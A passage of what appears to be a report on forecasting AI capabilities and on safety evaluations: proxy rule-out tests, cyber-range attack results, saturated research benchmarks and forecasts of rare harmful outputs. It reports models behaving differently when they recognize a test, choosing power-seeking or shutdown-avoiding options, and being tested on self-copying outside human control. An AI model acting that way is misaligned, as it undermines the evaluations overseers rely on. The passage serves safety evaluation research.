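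With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the problems. It succeeded on one in all six attempts and on another in all four, while 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems all failed. As with METR's software tasks, an average success rate is weak evidence about any one problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page reports that by 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from any source, many of them from OpenAI's release. The 3% score was little indication that a quarter of the problems would be solved within two months, although those solutions did not have to meet the benchmark's limits on budget and method.

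Scores on other research problems were much higher. First Proof (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in October, all with known solutions of at most 12 pages. ProofCouncil, a system that makes many calls to Astra, solved nine, and Astra alone solved seven. Each solved two more than in the previous round. Research mathematics therefore includes both problems that Astra usually solves and problems that it almost never solves. Saying that AI has reached the research stage is of little use as a forecast without specifying which problems and how difficult they are.

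A general ability score alone might have predicted that models would keep improving, but not when one would first solve an open problem. For that, a forecaster would also have needed an estimate of the problem's difficulty, which nobody could get from test results while every model scored zero.

### When easy problems go wrong

Some critics drew the opposite conclusion from school mathematics. In October 2024, several of the Apple researchers who later wrote the puzzle study published *GSM-Symbolic*, which turned GSM8K word problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Scores varied between versions that should have been equally difficult, and usually dropped when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant sentence lowered scores further, by up to about 65%. In a problem about counting kiwis, for example, some models subtracted the five that were described as smaller than average.

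The researchers argued that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning. If so, there was little reason to expect the same kind of model to solve problems unlike any it had seen, and many readers took the paper as evidence that AI progress in mathematics would stall. Within nine months of the paper, AI systems had won Olympiad gold, and within 19 months one had disproved the unit distance conjecture.

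The experiment was sound, and the weakness lasted. Gema and colleagues found that, as late as 2025, irrelevant numbers still lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on simple counting questions when it reasoned at length. But a model that gets distracted on one question in ten may still solve problems that few people can. On hard mathematics, it can also try many times and discard the attempts that fail a check. The failures were therefore good evidence of unreliability on easy questions, but not of the limit of what models could do. The logistic model assumes that a system able to solve a hard item will nearly always solve an easy one, so forecasters who relied on that assumption mistook careless errors for a lack of ability.

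### An easier and a harder task in five areas

Benchmarks and olympiads favor problems with clear answers. Ajeya Cotra tried to cover other work too, with a pair of forecasts in each of five areas. In January 2026, Cotra named one task in each area that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Cotra scored them in *Hurtling through 2026*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), with much of the checking left to two AI models. This was the position on 13 August:

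| Area | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player after 50 hours of Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
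| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour game as good as a classic of its kind | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

The probabilities implied that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be done by December. With more than four months left, about three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones were already done. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. Whether the paper milestone has been met depends on how it is defined. AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people who replied to Cotra on X doubted that agents could explain their results well enough to write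 the paper alone.

Within each area, AI did not clearly finish any harder task before the easier one paired with it. Across areas, however, the order in which AI completed tasks did not match how difficult people find them. AI had arguably written a paper for a top mathematics journal, which few people could do, but Cotra could find no clear case of AI organizing a birthday party, which almost any parent can do. Cotra chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to favor AI, so the contrast with messier work may be even greater.

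However, the lack of a birthday party organized by AI agents may not mean that they are unable to organize one. Cotra thinks they might manage it if somebody took enough trouble to set them up, but that nobody wants to put that much effort into a child's party. Mathematicians and AI companies had put a great deal of effort into open math problems. The order in which AI masters tasks, which a forecaster might read as their order of difficulty, therefore partly reflects the order in which people have tried them.

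## Using easier tests to rule out dangerous capabilities

Safety testers often use easy tasks to show what a model can't do. Before releasing a model, a developer wants evidence that it can't, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Several developers have published safety frameworks that name such abilities and the precautions each one requires. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets its cyberattack threshold at a model that would let a moderately skilled person find valuable new security flaws and automate attacks on them. Testing this directly would take many such people, realistic targets and a lot of time. Developers therefore often give the model an easier proxy task, and if it fails, they conclude that it can't do the dangerous one either.

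### What a failed test shows

The rule-out argument assumes that any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the proxy. If so, a model that fails the proxy can't do the dangerous task. But passing the proxy doesn't show that a model can do the dangerous task, just as most people who can swim a length of a pool couldn't swim the English Channel.

In practice the premise is only probably true. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has the dangerous ability. The table shows how a proxy test's result should change that estimate, depending on how many models with and without the ability would pass.

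| Pass rate with the ability | Pass rate without it | Chance of the ability after a failure | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 1% | 17% |
| 70% | 50% | 6% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 2% | 10% |

In the first row, a failure is reassuring and a pass is only mildly worrying. In the second, dangerous models fail the proxy fairly often, so a failure is much less reassuring. The third row describes a saturated test. A failure would still be informative, but hardly any model fails, and a pass doesn't change the tester's estimate.

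The argument also assumes that a model that fails the proxy task can't do it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its suite of short hacking tasks to keep results comparable over time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not always solve one of the six longest tasks under this limit, but succeeded on every attempt without the limit. Refusals can also look like inability. Anthropic therefore tests several versions of a model saved during training, including some without safety training, and uses the best score.

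### Models that fail easy questions and solve hard ones

The main premise is doubtful if models often fail easy tasks while succeeding at harder ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern across five kinds of task in 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project.

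| Task | Content | Measure of difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Numbers of 1 to 100 digits | How many times a digit is carried |
| Anagrams | Words of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is |
| Science | Multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's ratings |
| Transforms | Edit or reformat a text, such as a schedule | Amount of text and of change |

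The researchers used a survey to convert these measures to a common scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. They asked the models each question in 15 different wordings.

On average, the models did worse on questions that people find harder, and the correlation was high in every case except BLOOM on addition. But the models were unreliable at almost every level of difficulty. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the easiest level, after adjusting for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

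This weakens a rule-out based on one or two easy tasks more than one based on many. Suppose a model that can do the dangerous task still fails each easy task 40% of the time. It would fail all of ten unrelated easy tasks only about once in 10,000 tests. The tasks have to be different, because repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same result, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data.

The wording of the problems also caused some of the failures. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3 and the early LLaMA models could solve some easy problems only when the researchers phrased them in particular ways. Models with further training to follow instructions were less sensitive to phrasing, though not at every level of difficulty.

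The newest model in the study dates from 2023, and none of the models reasoned at length or used tools. Newer models no longer fail some of the easy tasks that models failed then. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (2026), GPT-5 got every question right on a set of short comprehension puzzles that critics had used to argue that language models understand poorly. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 2023 also got every question right when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers instead of reading its replies. At least that model already had the ability in 2023, and the original testing method missed it.

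Models still fail other easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some of METR's tasks that take people less than 15 minutes, although it solved many that take more than eight hours. AISI likewise wrote in May 2026 that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

A better choice of proxies might solve part of the problem. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) fitted the simple logistic curve to the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. The curve gave a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure 93.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% when they treated all tasks as equally difficult and 50% for guessing. The 93.7% is somewhat inflated because they tested the curve on the same results they had fitted it to. Still, it suggests that mostly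 the same tasks are hard for different agents.

That order is hard to predict. When Krsteski and Meyer predicted difficulty from task descriptions and related features, their predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the fitted difficulties, and 0.23 for benchmarks the predictor had not seen. Someone designing a rule-out test would therefore do better to choose proxy tasks by earlier models' results than by how easy the tasks look. But if no model has yet done the dangerous task, there is no record of which easier tasks models master before it.

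### Credit for milestones and hints

With a pass-or-fail test, testers get no warning until the first model passes. They can get an earlier signal by dividing a long task into milestones and counting how many a model reaches.

AISI does this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None completed the attack, so all seven would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test. But with 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

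If all steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, the average number of completed steps would be

average = q × (1 − q³²) / (1 − q)

where q is the chance of completing a step. The first two rows of the table start from the measured averages. The last starts from a 60% chance of completing the whole attack and works backwards.

| Average steps | Chance per step (q) | Chance of completing all 32 |
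|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (GPT-4o) | 63% | Less than one in a million |
| 9.8 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 91% | 5% |
| 25 | 98% | 60% |

GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 are far apart on this scale, but a tester who ran each model ten times and counted only complete attacks would probably have seen none from either.

Later results were close to the last row. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. By May, AISI had tested a later version, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 3 of 10.

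The step counts showed progress but were a poor guide to when models would complete the attack. Over the 18 months before February 2026, the average rose by 0.45 steps a month, a rate that would have put a complete attack about four years away. Extrapolating −log(q) instead, as OpenAI did in its forecast for GPT-4, would have predicted a 60% success rate after about 20 months, but it took three. Part of the difference comes from the token budget. The later attempts used up to 100 million tokens, and the earlier paper had found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million increased the number of steps by up to 59%. The step counts gave even less warning on AISI's other range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system called Cooling Tower. The best models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps in February, and by May the later version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of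 10 attempts.

The steps also differ in difficulty. The best attempt in the February paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but a human expert would have needed only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours, or 43%, to complete those steps. Models can also get stuck. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that we can't tell from the step count whether such a model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

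Hints can help tell these apart. If a model completes a task after a tester gives it one missing technique, it probably lacked only that technique. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous capabilities and scored them partly by the size of the hint they needed. Some tasks were steps a model might take to copy itself and operate without human control. The researchers recorded which milestones the models reached and estimated how much information a human expert had to supply for a model to finish.

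Researchers measured in bits how much information an expert had to give a model for it to complete a task. If a model proposes eight possible actions and an expert picks the right one, the expert supplies at most three bits, because 2³ = 8. A model that needs this help at four points in a task needs at most 12 bits in all. A model that needs zero bits can do the task alone.

The score in bits is roughly the negative base-2 logarithm of the pass rate. If the model had chosen at random among its eight proposals at each of the four points, it would have succeeded once in 2¹², or 4,096, attempts. An expert can estimate the pass rate from a single guided attempt, whereas a tester who reran the task would need thousands. If later models need fewer bits, a forecaster can extend the trend before any model succeeds unaided. However, the method takes an expert's time, and another expert might give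 different hints. Phuong and colleagues found no strong dangerous capabilities in the Gemini 1.0 models but reported early warning signs.

Two newer models have since solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest and previously unsolved range. AISI spent five months building it, and it has stronger defenses than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the number of completed attempts at 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, so concluding from its failure that AI models couldn't solve the range would have been out of date within months. That conclusion might have been wrong even in July, since AISI says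 GPT-5.6 Sol could perhaps have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt.

Passing this test is stronger evidence of danger than passing an ordinary proxy, because Zero Energy is much closer to a real attack. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. One criterion for that level is carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal, and AISI says its results support the rating. But AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. So the result doesn't show that the public version could break into a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

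### How the AI research tests ran out

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Anthropic's tests of whether its models can do AI research are a well-documented example. One threshold in the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company could not test this by having a model do the job for a year, so it used shorter tasks, such as speeding up code for AI chips, training a small language model and writing a compiler.

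| Model | Date | Main basis for the judgment | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Proxy tests near their limits, and staff opinion | Below the threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Survey of 16 staff | Below the threshold |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Overall judgment, with many tests saturated | Catastrophic risk low |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Comparison with human engineers and with the expected trend | Well below human engineers |
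| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Comparison with Mythos 5 and with research staff | Below the threshold |

Anthropic had already written of Opus 4.5 that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". For Opus 4.6, benchmark scores below certain cutoffs would have ruled out the dangerous capabilities, but the model roughly reached those cutoffs, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety.

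The result on one task depended heavily on the software around the model. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, using experimental software, made a piece of code run 427 times faster. This is well past the 300-fold mark that Anthropic associates with about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic says the experimental software more than doubled the result from its standard set-up, so the standard result must have been below 214-fold, well short of the mark.

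Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because Opus 4.6 had saturated the benchmarks. The company reported that none of them believed the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with the tools available then or soon afterwards.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this survey evidence inadequate. The most reassuring answer available was that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace such a researcher within three months, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer. Five people at first gave more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them and later said that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered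 the question. It also noted that employees were told the survey would help rule the threshold in or out, and that the survey asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use in which no one credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. This record of use is good evidence, but a developer can't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

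METR had two deeper objections. First, Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for every other kind of research, assuming that a model would automate AI research before, say, weapons research. Short tasks were therefore a proxy for a research job, which was itself a proxy for all of science. METR thought the second proxy was probably sound but said that Anthropic should have argued for it. Second, AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. This objection now looks well founded. In July, Anthropic still judged that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff. But METR's October assessment found that AI abilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier, a change that a test for full automation can't detect.

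Anthropic responded to the loss of its tests in two ways. First, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5. Its policy required these reports only for models above the threshold, so Anthropic no longer had to prove that a model was below it. Then, in a new version of the policy, it put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card. By June, Anthropic was citing the fact that Mythos 5's abilities in AI research were on the expected trend. This is a forecast from earlier models, so it has the usual risks of extrapolation and doesn't rule out dangerous capabilities.

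Something similar has happened in biology. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not provide the expertise to create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) found that the same conclusion about the next version depended largely on tests run by people. The newest automated test for this threshold was from May, two models earlier.

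Saturated tests can also make it hard to tell dangerous models apart. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to the maximum. The April version of Mythos Preview was much better at turning security flaws into working attacks, but those scores barely showed it.

### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

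Besides knowing whether a model can do something dangerous, a developer needs to know how often a model that normally refuses will give a harmful answer anyway. A small test can miss rare harmful answers by chance. If none of 1,000 test prompts produces a harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean 3,000 harmful answers in a million similar prompts.

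Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare harmful answers before any occurred. They measured each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, which is usually tiny but not zero, rather than recording only whether it produced one. They then estimated how high this probability would be for the riskiest prompt in a much larger collection.

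Their method comes from extreme value theory, which statisticians use to estimate things like the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. It predicts that

−log(p) = A / n^k

where p is the probability for the riskiest of n prompts, and A and k are constants. This has the same form as OpenAI's formula for GPT-4, with the number of prompts in place of compute. Jones and colleagues fitted it to the ten riskiest prompts in each test. In this invented example, the developer has measured the first two rows and predicts the rest:

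| Number of prompts | −log(p) | Probability for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. From tests of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts, they predicted how risky the riskiest prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000, up to 900 times as many as they had tested.

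The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the riskiest of 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the whole test set instead of its riskiest prompts, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. This difference matters most for safety, because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

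In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This is quick to compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Those forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.5. Forecasts of whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

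Small risks add up across many prompts, so the total risk is greater than that of the riskiest single prompt. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 86%. When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to forecast this combined risk, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

They also looked at choices a model might make without any attacker, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about what it would do. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points on questions where no instruction in the test set had made the model prefer the bad choice, which are the cases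 where a developer would most need a forecast.

A popular model answers billions of prompts a day, so a real forecast would have to extend much further than 900 times the size of the test. The researchers expect the straight line on a logarithmic graph to continue, but they could not afford to check. They also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when a prompt fails. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* (2026) reports that some kinds of misbehavior became modestly more common when Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal signs of recognizing a test.
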